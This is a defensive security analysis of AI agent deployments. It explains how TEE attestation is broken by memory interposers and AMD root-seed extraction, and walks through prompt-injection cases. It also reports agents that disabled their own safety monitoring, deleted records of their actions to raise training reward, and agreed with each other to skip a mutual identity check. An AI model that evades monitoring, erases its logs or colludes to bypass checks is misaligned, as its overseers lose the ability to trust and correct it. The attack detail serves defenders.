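Suppose a policy engine always writes its answer, "allow" or "deny", to the same memory address. Someone watching the wires between processor and memory can't decrypt the answer, but sees one of the same two ciphertexts each time. Once they have seen the ciphertext for a payment they know the engine denied, they can recognize every later denial.

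Intel's earlier TEE for personal computers avoided this by varying the encryption with every write. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues attribute the weaker method to the increase in protected memory from 512 megabytes to a terabyte. In *TEE Anchor*, Sakurai (2026) adds that Intel dropped the older design partly because it was slow, so a stronger replacement for servers is unlikely to arrive soon.

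The TEE.fail attack uses an interposer, a device that sits between a memory module and its slot and records the traffic. The attacker also controls the machine's operating system, which lets them decide when the protected program runs and which data passes through the interposer.

They target the software that makes digital signatures. To sign a message, the software processes a secret number a few bits at a time, fetching a table entry for each group of bits. The table's contents aren't secret, so the attacker can work out which ciphertext belongs to which entry. Each fetch then reveals a few bits of the secret number. They needed to observe only one signature to recover the whole number and calculate the private key from it.

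Earlier research put the cost of watching a server's memory this way at about $170,000. Chuang and colleagues did it for under $1,000 with second-hand parts, and they think a hobbyist could too. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, calls it a three-minute attack, while *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an assessment by an employee of the blockchain company Ritual, puts the time needed at about 15 minutes.

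### Forged reports from an up-to-date machine

On Intel servers, a small protected program holds a provisioning key that Intel has certified for that machine. The provisioning key certifies a second key, which signs attestation reports. Chuang and colleagues extracted the provisioning key, used it to certify their own signing key, and could then sign reports for code that wasn't running in a TEE.

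The machine they took it from had Intel's "UpToDate" status, meaning it had every security update Intel required. Rejecting machines with known flaws, as a careful verifier does, therefore wouldn't have helped. According to the Ritual employee's assessment, the researchers produced a report with nonsensical measurements, and it still passed at the UpToDate level.

The researchers also bypassed NVIDIA's attestation. A GPU's signed report shows that a genuine GPU exists in a protected state, but the verifier relies on the CPU's TEE to confirm that this GPU is the one doing the work. With a forged CPU report, the researchers could present a GPU report from a different computer as their own. They did this with two applications, including a chat interface for a language model, and both passed NVIDIA's checks while running without any protection.

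The results on AMD's newest chips were more limited. An AMD feature stops the hypervisor from reading encrypted memory, but it doesn't stop a device on the memory wires. Chuang and colleagues extracted an application's signing keys from ordinary encryption software inside a confidential VM, but not the key that signs AMD's attestation reports. The attack could therefore steal an agent's credentials from memory but didn't by itself produce forged AMD reports.

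A related attack, Battering RAM, alters memory traffic instead of only recording it. Its interposer makes two addresses point to the same memory location, so the attacker can read and change protected data through the second address. Intel (2025) says an integrity-checking mode on its newer server processors gives additional protection against this type of attack. That mode is unlikely to help much against TEE.fail, because TEE.fail changes nothing in memory.

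### AMD's chain of keys

AMD's attestation keys are harder to reach from the memory wires because a separate secure processor on the chip handles them. In *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, Shen and Qin (2026) attacked that processor's firmware instead.

They had to overcome a defence AMD built after an earlier failure. AMD's first chips with encrypted virtual machines signed every report with one fixed key. An attacker could load old firmware with a known flaw, use the flaw to steal the key, and sign false reports that the machine ran the latest version.

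Newer chips use the secret in their fuses, called the root seed, to produce a different key for each firmware version. Versions run from 0 to 255, and the chip calculates a seed for each one by repeated hashing:

seed for version *n* − 1 = hash(seed for version *n*)

The root seed is the seed for version 255. Firmware at version 10 receives the result after 245 hashes, and firmware at version 3 receives the result after 252. Anyone with the version 10 seed can hash it seven more times to get the version 3 seed, which AMD allows on purpose so that a machine can still prove it is running an older release. Going from version 3 to version 10 would mean running the hash function backwards, which nobody can feasibly do. (The real scheme adds a final hash and repeats the process for three layers of firmware.)

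An attacker who breaks old firmware should therefore get only old keys. The verifier rejects reports that carry the old version number.

Shen and Qin first loaded an early firmware release, which still carries a valid AMD signature, and used a flaw in how the chip decrypts it to run their own code on the secure processor. This gave them only the seed for the lowest version. They agree that AMD's chain would normally stop an attacker from getting any further.

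But Shen and Qin found that the chip protects the fuses poorly. Firmware that runs after start-up can't read the root seed, but it can write to the security fuses, and they found two ways to use that to recover the seed. An attacker who has the root seed only has to hash forwards to calculate the key for any version, including ones AMD hasn't released. They can then sign reports that look as if they came from a fully patched machine.

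The attack requires administrator rights on the host and the ability to replace its firmware, which administrators can do remotely through a server's management controller. AMD designed this protection to withstand an attacker with those powers. An earlier team extracted the same seed in 2021, but they did it by disturbing the chip's power supply, which requires physical access.

### Which AMD chips, and what AMD said

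Shen and Qin demonstrated the attack on an EPYC 7413, a server processor from AMD's "Milan" generation (the EPYC 7003 series), which was the first with the current form of protection. The next two generations check a hash of the decrypted firmware, which blocks the route Shen and Qin used to get in. They didn't test whether the fuses on those newer chips have the same weakness.

Other routes into the secure processor may exist. AMD (2026) released fixes in May for a separate flaw that could let a host's administrator run code on it. An attacker who did so would still need a way to reach the root seed, and nobody has shown one on the newer chips.

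AMD has responded to the two halves of the Milan attack separately. Its *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* (2026) describes the first half, running code through old firmware, as a legacy attack that AMD mitigated in 2021 and that isn't possible on modern firmware. Shen and Qin reported the second half, the seed extraction, on April 8, 2026. Three weeks later, AMD told them that an internal expert "doesn't believe any action is necessary" because the attacker must already have carried out the first half.

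This reasoning fails against a malicious host. The host's operator chooses which firmware to load and can return to a release from before the 2021 mitigation, because the code that accepts it is built into the chip and can't be changed. The mitigation raised the version number so that old firmware would never receive the newer keys, but extracting the root seed defeats this protection.

### What a forged report obtains from an agent's verifier

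The key service described earlier releases the invoice agent's bank credential only to approved code. Suppose an attacker with a stolen provisioning key or root seed wants that credential. They write a report containing the approved measurement, which they can copy from one of the agent's genuine reports. They add the service's nonce and a hash of their own public key, then sign the report.

The forged report's signature traces back to Intel or AMD, its measurement matches, and its nonce is fresh, so the service encrypts the bank credential to the attacker's key. The attacker doesn't need to break into the real agent's machine, and the real agent keeps working normally.

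Guardrail proofs fail in the same way. A developer who can forge reports could switch off the filter, write any answer, and sign a report with the filter's measurement and a hash of that answer. The proof-of-guardrail prototype avoids these particular attacks because Amazon's system signs its reports. A version that ran on the developer's own Intel server would be exposed to TEE.fail, because the developer, whom the proof is meant to check, would have physical access to the machine.

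The attacker also needs only one machine. Each key identifies a particular chip, but many verifiers accept a report from any genuine chip, so an attacker can use a single second-hand server to impersonate a protected machine anywhere. The risk is greater when machines share secrets. Chuang and colleagues tested Secret, a blockchain network whose machines all hold the same master key inside their TEEs. By extracting one machine's private key, they obtained the master key and could read confidential data from the whole network. A company that gave the same decryption key to 500 protected agents would run a similar risk.

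A forged report doesn't give the attacker any permissions that the credential lacks. If the bank itself limits payments to $5,000 and to approved suppliers, those limits still apply.

### Replacing a token and replacing a chip

After the thief stole Drift's tokens, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of them in a day, and customers could reconnect with new ones. Recovery from a hardware leak depends on whether the stolen key, the flaw that exposed it, or both are permanently built into the chip.

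| What leaked | How to cut off the stolen key | What stays broken |
|---|---|---|
| Access token | the issuer revokes it and issues another | whatever let the thief in, until someone repairs it |
| Intel provisioning key | Intel revokes the machine's certificate | the memory encryption, for the life of the processor |
| Root seed of a Milan chip | verifiers stop accepting that chip | the seed and the fuse protection |

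According to the Ritual employee's assessment, a factory reset gives an Intel machine a new platform ID, so a verifier with a current list of approved IDs will reject reports made under the old one. But anyone who still has physical access can repeat the attack on the new key. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that it can't change the memory encryption with a microcode update, the usual way to fix a processor after sale.

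The Milan case is worse because new firmware doesn't help. The chip calculates the keys for every future version from the same root seed, so whoever has the seed can calculate them too. A verifier can't rely on proof that a chip has the latest update, since the attacker can forge it. It can refuse chips whose seeds it knows have leaked, refuse all Milan chips, or accept only those whose operators it trusts. Shen and Qin's proposed repairs, such as blocking writes to the seed's fuses, are mainly for designers of future chips.

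Some flaws exposed by physical attacks can be repaired. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* announced firmware fixes in December 2025 for another attack that requires physical access, although AMD considers such attacks outside the scope of its protection. The reports then include a setting that relates to the fix, but on a Milan chip, someone with the root seed could forge that setting too.

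Revocation also depends on somebody noticing the theft. The Drift thief left queries in Salesforce's logs, but an attacker can extract a hardware key from an offline machine. In *How to recover trust in Intel TDX platform*, a question on Intel's customer forum, Elod points out that a thief could take a processor's key months or years before a company buys the processor second-hand. Elod asked Intel how long recovery takes and when verifiers would start rejecting reports made with a stolen key. Nobody had replied by November 2025.

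### "Out of scope"

Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) confirms that the attack affects Intel's fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon processors and the Xeon 6, and says that physical attacks of this kind remain out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) also treats such attacks as out of scope and says that AMD plans no mitigations for that reason.

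The companies have been consistent about this. Intel wrote in a 2021 technical paper that its server memory encryption gives limited confidentiality against physical attackers and doesn't protect data from alteration or replay. Buyers who read it should not have relied on the encryption to stop an interposer.

Schneier objects that physical access is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against". His complaint is fair for customers who bought the technology to avoid trusting the cloud company, because that company can physically reach the servers. One of his readers, Rob Stubbs, replies that TEEs still protect data from malicious software on the same machine, and that resisting every physical attack would require the tamper-proof casing of a hardware security module. The protection against software is still useful on the Intel chips that TEE.fail broke, because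 an intruder who has an administrator's login but can't reach the server rack can't attach an interposer.

Declaring physical attacks out of scope leaves the Milan attack unanswered, since it uses only software.

Intel advises anyone relying on a report to understand how well the platform's owner protects it physically. But a standard report doesn't identify the machine's owner or location, so the verifier can't use it to tell a guarded data centre from somebody's basement.

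### How much a guarded building helps

Large data centres make an interposer attack difficult. Google's have armed guards, biometric locks and constant surveillance, according to the Ritual employee's assessment. An attacker would have to bring equipment inside, fit it to a particular customer's server and remove it without a colleague reporting them. The employee considers this adequate protection against most attackers.

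The cloud company could order the attack itself. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) assumes that it wouldn't, because if caught it would lose far more in reputation and future business than the data was worth. That assumption is sensible for a large company and an invoice agent that spends $5,000 at a time, but weaker when a single employee stands to gain or a government orders the company to cooperate in secret.

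The networks affected by TEE.fail and similar attacks seem to have reached the same view. Several had let anyone with a valid attestation report join. The Ritual employee found that every network that responded publicly either already restricted who could run a machine or began to do so.

### Tying a report to a known place

Restricting who may join requires a way to recognize approved machines. Most of the proposals use an identifier unique to each processor, which the chip's maker includes in its certificates or the report. Someone the verifier trusts publishes or signs a list of approved identifiers, and the verifier checks that the processor's identifier is on it.

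A key stolen from a different machine then stops working. The attacker can forge anything the key signs, but Intel's certificate ties the key to the chip it came from. If the attacker extracted the key from a server at home, the certificate contains that server's identifier, which isn't on the list.

Google now runs such a list for its Intel-based confidential VMs. Google's *TDX CVM attestation and provenance* shows how a customer can look up the processor's identifier in a public registry to find the machine's zone and the date Google last renewed its attestation certificates. A second check ties the report to the customer's own virtual machine. Flashbots, which develops blockchain software that relies on TEEs, has added the registry lookup to its verification code, though it would have preferred a method that any hosting company could use.

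Intel has designed Platform Ownership Endorsements, in which a machine's owner signs the machine's identifier. The design is for Intel chips only. Benny_Intel announced the first version of a tool for extracting the identifiers in *Platform Ownership Endorsements*.

TEE Anchor, which Sakurai published in September 2026, extends the idea to AMD and Arm as well. It works in two stages:

1. The organization checks a new server's attestation evidence and reads the chip's identifier from it. It then signs a certificate containing the identifier, using its own key.
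2. A verifier performs the usual attestation, checks the organization's certificate, and compares the two identifiers. A mismatch means that the report came from some other machine.

The second stage added about five milliseconds in Sakurai's tests, which measured speed and didn't include an attempt to fool the system. The Arm version ran on an emulator because no suitable hardware was on sale. The organization can also revoke a machine's certificate as soon as it suspects a problem or sells the server, without waiting for the chip's maker.

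Rezabek and colleagues' more demanding system links the processor's report to a second report from a TPM whose certificate comes from the cloud provider. When a customer rents a whole machine, the system can also confirm that the approved hypervisor started. This check helps because a hostile hypervisor can sometimes infer secrets without physical access to the hardware. However, each TPM report takes roughly 300 to 550 milliseconds, and attackers could also exploit a flaw in the TPM.

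Some blockchain companies formed the Proof of Cloud Alliance to avoid depending on the cloud provider's word. Its members visit data centres and record which processors are there. zkVerify (2025), a member, reports that the first ceremony covered five machines at two hosting companies, OVH and Leaseweb. Several independent witnesses are harder to bribe than one, but sending people to look at individual processors won't scale to a large cloud.

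### Machines that move, and keys stolen earlier

All of these lists can go out of date. *Mind the Gap* (Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach, 2026) describes a dishonest data-centre operator who moves an approved server to a private location. The server's identifier is still valid, so it keeps passing the check until the approval expires or the provider corrects its records. In the meantime, the operator can attach an interposer.

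Phala, whose software was among the systems that TEE.fail broke, advertises that Proof of Cloud can detect and revoke relocated hardware immediately. That seems inconsistent with how the scheme works now. The alliance plans a level with continuous monitoring, but according to the Ritual employee's assessment, only the human witnesses were in operation. A witness can't confirm that a server is still where they saw it months earlier.

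A thief could also have extracted the key before the machine joined the list. Sakurai leaves the supply chain to the organization and suggests resetting a machine's identity when it arrives, which works for Intel's chips. A Milan processor is harder to reset because its root seed is in the fuses. A thief could extract the seed, sell the processor to a respectable hosting company, and wait for the company to approve it. The thief could then forge reports from anywhere, using an identifier on the company's list.

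A location check also does not stop the Milan attack when it takes place inside the data centre. An intruder who controls the host's software can extract the seed from a server that is where the registry places it, so the forged report passes the check. AMD offers cloud companies a separate signing key that identifies the provider, but Shen and Qin note that the chip's own key protects the delivery of this provider key. An attacker with the root seed could plausibly obtain the provider key too.

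### The trust that comes back

Confidential computing was meant to let a company use a cloud server without trusting the cloud's operator. Flashbots now says its users must include the hosting provider in their trust model. The operator has to keep intruders and its own staff away from the hardware, list only machines it controls, and promptly remove any that leave.

On chips without a flaw like Milan's, the finance department has to trust the operator less than it would on an ordinary server. An administrator at a desk still can't read the invoice agent's memory, and the department relies on the operator only for its building and records. On Milan, the department also has to trust everyone who can replace the host's firmware.

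The change matters more for a rented agent. The finance department can't let the developer run the guardrail on their own server, however good the attestation report looks. The department could instead require a machine in Google's registry, where the developer can't attach an interposer. The developer then couldn't forge the proof with TEE.fail unless somebody at Google helped, or somebody had stolen the machine's key before Google installed the machine.

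## Which attacker each approach stops

The attackers in these cases had different kinds of access. The Drift thief held copied tokens, the EchoLeak attacker needed only an email address to write to, and the Milan attack required control of a server's firmware. The table compares five kinds of protection against the six sources of harm. Two of its rows, physical access and an agent's own errors, are not among the four attacker classes in the confidential-computing survey.

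"Stops" means the attack fails if the protection works as designed. "Limits" means the attack fails only some of the time or does less damage.

| Source of harm | Identity checks | Scope checks | Intent checks | Hardware-held keys | Attested execution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone who writes content the agent reads | does not address | limits | limits | does not address | does not address |
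| Credential thief | limits | limits | does not address | stops | limits |
| Operator of the host machine | does not address | limits | does not address | limits | stops |
| Dishonest provider or peer agent | does not address | limits | limits | does not address | limits |
| Someone with physical access | does not address | limits | does not address | limits | limits |
| The agent itself, erring | does not address | limits | limits | does not address | does not address |

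The entries assume that identity checks use key-bound tokens and that the key is stored in an ordinary file. The bank enforces the scope rules, and the intent check runs beside the agent. A hardware-held key is stored in a chip that signs whatever the agent's software sends it. Attested execution means that the agent runs in a trusted execution environment (TEE) and that the bank or a key service verifies the TEE's report.

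### The less obvious entries

Scope checks limit all six sources of harm because they apply to every request, regardless of who sends it or why. A hijacked agent, a thief and a confused agent all face the same $5,000 cap and the same list of suppliers. Scope checks don't fully stop any of the six, because a $4,900 payment the company doesn't owe still passes if it goes to an approved supplier. They limit the host's operator only if the bank enforces the rules, where the operator can't change them.

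Key binding stops a thief only if the thief copied the token without the key. A chip prevents the key from being copied, so the entry for a chip-held key is "stops", provided the bank demands fresh proof of the key with each request. Attested execution is weaker against a thief because a TEE hides a bearer token only while the agent holds it, and a copy that leaks into another company's log file works from anywhere. An intent check beside the agent doesn't cover the thief's requests, which go straight to the bank.

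The host's operator can't copy a key out of a chip but can use software to make the chip sign a payment. A TEE can prevent this by keeping the operator out of the agent's memory, but whether it does depends heavily on the processor. On AMD's Milan chips, an operator who has extracted the root seed can forge the attestation report, so it would be wrong to say that a TEE stops them.

The row for dishonest providers and peers covers two situations. If the courier's billing agent sends a request to the finance department's agent, the department's own intent check can treat the request as untrusted text. But if the department rents its agent, the agent's developer runs the intent check and may have switched it off. Attestation can prove that a public guardrail ran, but the developer can keep testing answers against that guardrail until harmful ones get through.

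Neither kind of hardware protects against an agent's own mistakes. OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that its agents had weakened internal safety monitoring while carrying out tasks, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). For the invoice agent, the most useful protection against error is an ordinary rule, such as refusing a second payment for the same invoice number.

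### A genuine key used by the wrong code

A valid signature shows that someone used a particular private key, but not which program used it. If an operator replaces the invoice agent with a modified copy and leaves the key in place, the bank keeps receiving valid signatures. Otsuka and colleagues say current credentials authenticate the container of an agent's identity and not its content.

SPIRE, which is on NIST's list of standards under consideration, partly addresses this in software. Before SPIRE issues a credential, a component on each machine checks the requesting program's properties, such as its user account and the hash of its container image. Another program on the machine therefore can't get the invoice agent's credential just by requesting it. But the component gets this information from the operating system, so whoever controls the operating system can falsify it.

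Remote attestation narrows the gap, because a report that includes the hash of the agent's public key ties each signature to measured code. But identical copies of an agent have identical measurements, and Otsuka and colleagues note that one agent identity can run as hundreds of copies at once. If companies' agents voted on which suppliers were reliable, one company could cast hundreds of votes from approved code. The timing of the check matters too. In the simulated university network described earlier, Nguyen and Husain checked an agent's configuration when a request entered the network, but didn't check the agents that the request reached later.

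### A sound log with missing entries

Many audit logs use a hash chain, in which each entry contains a hash of the one before it. If an outside party keeps a recent hash, nobody can change or delete earlier entries without being detected. But *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (2026) points out that an action that was never recorded leaves no gap in the chain. Suppose the invoice agent makes two payments through the gateway and a third through a browser that is logged in to the bank. The gateway's log passes every cryptographic test even though it is missing the third payment.

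A log can lose records without an attacker. In tests described in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026), a log silently lost 9.66% of its records when two programs wrote to it at once, and 31.32% when eight did. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* cites agents that deleted records of their own actions, in some cases unprompted, when doing so raised their reward in training.

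*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) calls its records "complete by construction" because the system writes one for every decision it makes. But the system makes no decision about actions that never reach the policy engine, such as the browser payment, so it doesn't record them.

*No Decision Without a Record* (2026) describes a stricter policy engine that answers only after it has safely stored a record of its decision. Every approved call therefore has a log entry, but a storage failure stops the agent's work. If the engine stores an approval and then fails to deliver it, the log lists a payment that may never have happened.

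Attestation can help detect deleted log entries. *HANSARD* (2026) proposes recorders at five points: calls to the model, tool calls, messages between agents, changes to memory, and delegation of work. The recorders keep their signing keys in a TEE and number the entries on each channel, so a deleted entry leaves a gap in the numbering. This protection covers only the channels that the recorders watch, so the browser payment would still leave no trace in the log.

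A simpler remedy is to compare the agent's log with one that somebody else writes. In *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, Zhao (2026) gives the example of a fictional firm that claims a person approves every external email. The agent, the server that issues approvals, and the mail gateway each keep records. If the gateway delivered an email that has no approval in a complete approval log, the claim is false. To support the claim, an auditor needs an approval for each email and evidence that the gateway recorded every email. Otherwise, the auditor cannot decide whether the claim is true.

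For the invoice agent, the bank statement can serve as the second record. A payment that appears on the statement but not in the agent's log exposes the browser route without special hardware. The statement won't show that the agent read the payroll folder, because the bank doesn't record file reads. From December 2027, the EU's AI Act will require some high-risk AI systems to allow automatic logging, but Zhao notes that the Act doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim.

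When no log is complete, the overlap between two of them can give an estimate of what both missed. The simplest version of this method, called capture-recapture, is

estimated total = (actions in log A × actions in log B) / actions in both

If log A has 90 actions, log B has 80, and 72 appear in both, the estimated total is 100. The two logs contain 98 different actions between them, so about two are missing from both. The estimate fails if the logs tend to lose the same records, for example in the same crash. With two telemetry logs alone, *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* obtained a range containing the true number in only 10 of 277 runs. Adding a record of the end state, such as the account balance for payments, made the missing actions countable.

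### A valid permission with the wrong result

In the shoe example, the user's signature on the AP2 limits fixed the shops, the products and the price, but it couldn't establish whether stiff racing shoes were suitable for slow jogs. Otsuka and colleagues call it a category error to treat cryptographic correctness as correctness of meaning. In their example, a hijacked agent steals the contents of a database while presenting a valid proof that it may query it.

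Attestation doesn't help with this gap. Kurtz and Krawiecka (2026) point out in *Who Governs the Machine?* that verifying a program's code comes close to verifying its behaviour only when the program's execution path is predictable. Attestation therefore gives the bank good evidence of which payments a policy engine will refuse, but little evidence of which payments a language model will request.

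A more detailed permission leaves less room for misuse. The finance department could sign a separate permission for each payment, listing the payee, amount and invoice number, but then its staff would be doing much of the work they bought the agent to do.

### One definition of integrity for emails and hosts

In both prompt injection and attacks by a hostile host, an outsider supplies a value and trusted software acts on it. *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (Dongol, 2026) gives a single definition of integrity for both. It compares the real system with a reference, an idealized version of the same system. For an agent, the reference carries out the same plan with a model that reads outsiders' text but never follows instructions in it. For a program that runs partly inside a TEE, the reference runs entirely inside it.

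The real system has integrity if an attacker can't make it do anything that an attacker couldn't also make the reference do. Let T(*r*) be the trusted inputs in a run *r*, such as the user's task. Let R(*r*) be the ordered list of those inputs together with the run's effects, such as payments and deletions. For any two runs *a* and *b* of the real system:

if T(*a*) = T(*b*) and R(*a*) ≠ R(*b*), then the reference has runs *a*′ and *b*′, from matching starting points, with R(*a*′) = R(*a*) and R(*b*′) = R(*b*)

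If two runs have the same trusted inputs but different results, something else caused the difference, usually the attacker's text. The reference must be able to produce both results, although the attacker may have to give it different text.

In Dongol's example, a user asks an agent to pay the invoice in Bob's latest email, and the plan takes the payee and the amount from the invoice. If the email also says to pay Mallory £1,000, an agent that obeys violates integrity, because no invoice could make the plan pay twice. Obeying an instruction to delete the email also violates integrity. But obeying an instruction to change the payee to Mallory does not. The injection gains the attacker nothing, because an attacker who writes the invoice could have named Mallory as the payee.

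The plan is the weakness in that last case. The invoice agent's plan takes the payee from the supplier records, so its reference would never include a payment to Mallory, and obeying the same instruction would be a violation.

Dongol's basic hardware example is a program that looks up a key in a table inside a TEE. Software outside the TEE, which the host controls, suggests where in the table to look. If the protected code checks the suggestion against its own table, every answer matches the reference. If it doesn't check, the host can make it return the value for a different key. A one-time-password device has a similar weakness if it stores its counter outside the protected area, because the host can restore an old counter and make the device issue the same password twice. The host could likewise make an invoice agent pay an invoice twice if the agent kept its list of paid invoices on the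 host's disk.

In every partly protected program that Dongol proves safe, the protected code either checks outside values against data the host can't change or doesn't use them. Checking an emailed account number against the supplier records follows the same rule.

Dongol applies a companion test to leaks, which asks whether the attacker can learn anything that the reference wouldn't reveal. Several common defences pass one test and fail the other:

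| Defence | Leaks nothing extra | Does nothing extra |
|---|---|---|
| Withdraw risky tools when the agent first reads untrusted text | passes | passes |
| Mark untrusted text and tell the model not to obey it | fails | fails |
| Let the agent fetch only one approved web address | passes | fails |
| Have the user approve the use of a tool | fails | fails |
| Have the user approve the exact call | passes | passes |

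These verdicts assume a worst-case model that obeys injected instructions, though the verdict on the last defence also assumes that it eventually stops. Approving a tool fails because the injected call can use up the approval before the legitimate call does. Withdrawing tools is safe but also blocks legitimate work, because an agent that loses its payment tool when it opens an email can't pay an honest invoice. A list of approved payees is more practical. It blocks payments to strangers, but not a second payment to a supplier on the list.

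Some attacks pass both tests. For example, a support agent might use a model to decide whether a customer's email contains the right credential. An attacker writes "you have verified me", the model accepts it, and the agent sends the order details. This passes both tests because an honest customer could have caused the same reply, and the reference already reveals whether a guessed credential is right. But the same email works for every customer's orders, while in the reference no single email could unlock two customers' orders. Dongol's strictest test catches the attack by requiring the same runs of the reference to match both the leak and the effects. Comparing the credential in ordinary code prevents the attack.

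A proof checker has verified the theory, but the verdicts apply to simplified models of the attacks. The definition of integrity also doesn't cover faults that no attacker can influence. An agent that pays both Bob and Mallory regardless of what the invoice says meets the definition, although its owner would still want to fix it.

### Attesting what an agent can do

A TEE's report identifies the code, but the bank may also want to know what the agent can do. Kurtz and Krawiecka describe proposals for capability attestation, in which signed statements attached to an agent's identity list its tools, the data it may access and the limits on its behaviour. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also uses "attestation" broadly, for any claim about an agent's permissions or guardrails that another party can verify without relying on the issuer's word.

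In A2A, Google's protocol for communication between agents, each agent already publishes a card listing its skills. Otsuka and colleagues point out that the agent's operator writes the card and no third party confirms it. A signature on the card shows only who published it.

If a third party is brought in, customers also have to trust that party. *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (2026) suggests that the third party publish a signed record of a public test that anyone can repeat. The third party could also put up money that it would lose if an audit showed it had exaggerated. These measures make dishonesty riskier, but a good test result doesn't restrict what the agent does next, and a developer can train an agent specifically to pass a public test.

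Kurtz and Krawiecka also suggest a more speculative, hardware-based version. If an agent's tools are fixed at the start of a session, the TEE could include them in its measurement. The invoice agent's report could then show that its only tools are a mailbox reader, a supplier lookup and a payment tool. This would be more useful to the bank than a list of claimed skills, because an agent without a shell or a browser has fewer ways to bypass the policy engine.

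The measurement still wouldn't show that the tools are free of flaws or suited to the task. Kurtz and Krawiecka warn that individually harmless tools can be combined to steal data. The agent could follow the courier's hidden instruction to put competitors' prices in a payment reference using only its ordinary tools.

### Are software checks enough?

The title of the AEGIS paper, *Attestation is All You Need*, suggests that software checks are enough, since its "attestation" comes from ordinary software. Li and colleagues argue that rules about permitted behaviour resist evasion, because disguising a forbidden action doesn't make it permitted. This is an advantage over filters that look for suspicious wording.

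AEGIS isn't designed to withstand a hostile operator. That is reasonable for many companies' internal agents, but not if an intruder gains an operator's powers unnoticed, as happened in the BRICKSTORM campaign.

Software checks are enough only while the defender actually controls the machines. They can't give a customer independent evidence about a server that someone else controls.

### Does every agent need a hardware identity?

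Parhar (2026) argues in *The Agentic Enterprise Needs a New Control Plane. It’s Identity* that every agent's credential must originate in tamper-resistant hardware, because attackers can forge, replay or steal software-issued ones at scale. Parhar is an executive at Entrust, which sells such hardware.

The argument is right about key theft, but software can prevent replay by requiring a fresh nonce. A signature made with a key stored in a file is as hard to forge as one made by a chip, until somebody steals the key. A credential's origin is a poor test, because the thief's copies of Drift's bearer tokens would have worked just as well if a hardware security module had signed them. Hardware protects against such theft when it holds the agent's own key and the service requires proof of that key. Okta blocked the use of its stolen Drift token without hardware identity, by accepting connections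 only from a list of approved IP addresses.

The conference slides *Trust Is the Next Bottleneck* (Confidential Computing Summit, 2026) compare agents to payment cards, where chips replaced easily cloned magnetic stripes. The comparison supports a narrower claim than the slides make, because a chip makes a card hard to copy but doesn't stop a fraudster from persuading its owner to make a payment.

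In an attack described in the slides, a one-cent bank transfer with a prompt injection in its memo field hijacked an AI agent at the bank Bunq. The slides' claim that running the agent in an attested environment would make this "impossible" is wrong because, as with EchoLeak, the text arrives after the measurement. According to the slides' own appendix, attestation doesn't stop prompt injection, and written rules should limit what a tricked agent can do.

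The Confidential Computing Summit slides also argue that hardware fails more openly than software, because the flaw is published and patched, and a new attestation follows. TEE.fail and the Milan attack don't fit that pattern, because no update repairs the hardware.

A hardware identity is worth adding when an attacker could do serious damage with a stolen key elsewhere, or when an outsider needs evidence about the agent's machine. An agent that summarizes public web pages and holds no valuable credentials has little need for one.

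### How the layers combine

*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) divides an agent into seven layers, from the model to governance, and presents a theorem that a control at one layer can't detect an attack confined to another. This supports using several controls. A control can also limit the damage from an attack it can't detect, as the bank's $5,000 cap limits losses from a prompt injection.

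For the invoice agent, each layer can protect against the failure of another. The key service keeps the bank credential from the host's operator, the policy engine restricts what a hijacked agent can do with the credential, and the bank's own limits still apply if the key service accepts a forged report.

The layers also share some assumptions, so they can fail together:

- Every action goes through the check. *APEX* explicitly excludes actions that bypass the interfaces it knows about, and a gateway, Omega's policy engine and a hardware-backed recorder have the same limitation. One forgotten browser login can defeat all four.
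- The trusted data is true. If an intruder edits the supplier records, every check that gets the payee's account from them will approve the wrong account.
- The people in charge make sound decisions. Someone writes the rules and someone approves the expected measurements, and an administrator who does both can undo both protections.

Three checks that each miss 10% of attacks will together miss 0.1% only if their failures are independent. The edited supplier record could get past all three.

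The checks also have to run outside the language model. Kurtz and Krawiecka cite an experiment in which two agents had instructions to verify each other's identity. In one run, they agreed to skip the check in one direction, apparently because their models treated the instruction as negotiable, whereas ordinary software would have refused the connection.

### What to adopt first

A company running an internal agent on its own machines should first list its agents, name a person responsible for each, and replace shared keys with separate, narrow credentials. Kurtz and Krawiecka put this work before hardware attestation because an attestation report about an unregistered agent is of little use. Next, the company should add a gateway with written rules, including a list of payees and a requirement that a human approve the exact call when a payee is new. Moving keys into chips comes after that.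 TEEs can wait, except for agents that handle especially sensitive data.

An agent on a rented cloud server needs hardware-rooted trust sooner. The company should still set limits at the bank first, because they are cheap and hold even if the host is hostile. Before sending any credentials or customer records, it should verify the TEE and confirm that the machine is in a known data centre. If an outside developer also supplies the agent, the company should ask for proof that a written payment rule ran, which is more useful than proof that a content filter ran.

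The finance department can't choose the software or machine behind a stranger's agent, such as the courier's billing agent. It should treat everything the agent sends as untrusted text and give it a short-lived token for one narrow task. For a payment, it should also require a commitment to the exact amount, signed by a company it can hold responsible. Attestation is useful only if someone the department trusts has examined the code behind the measurement. If the courier's agent announces new bank details, the department should still call the courier on a number already on file, even if the attestation report is perfect.
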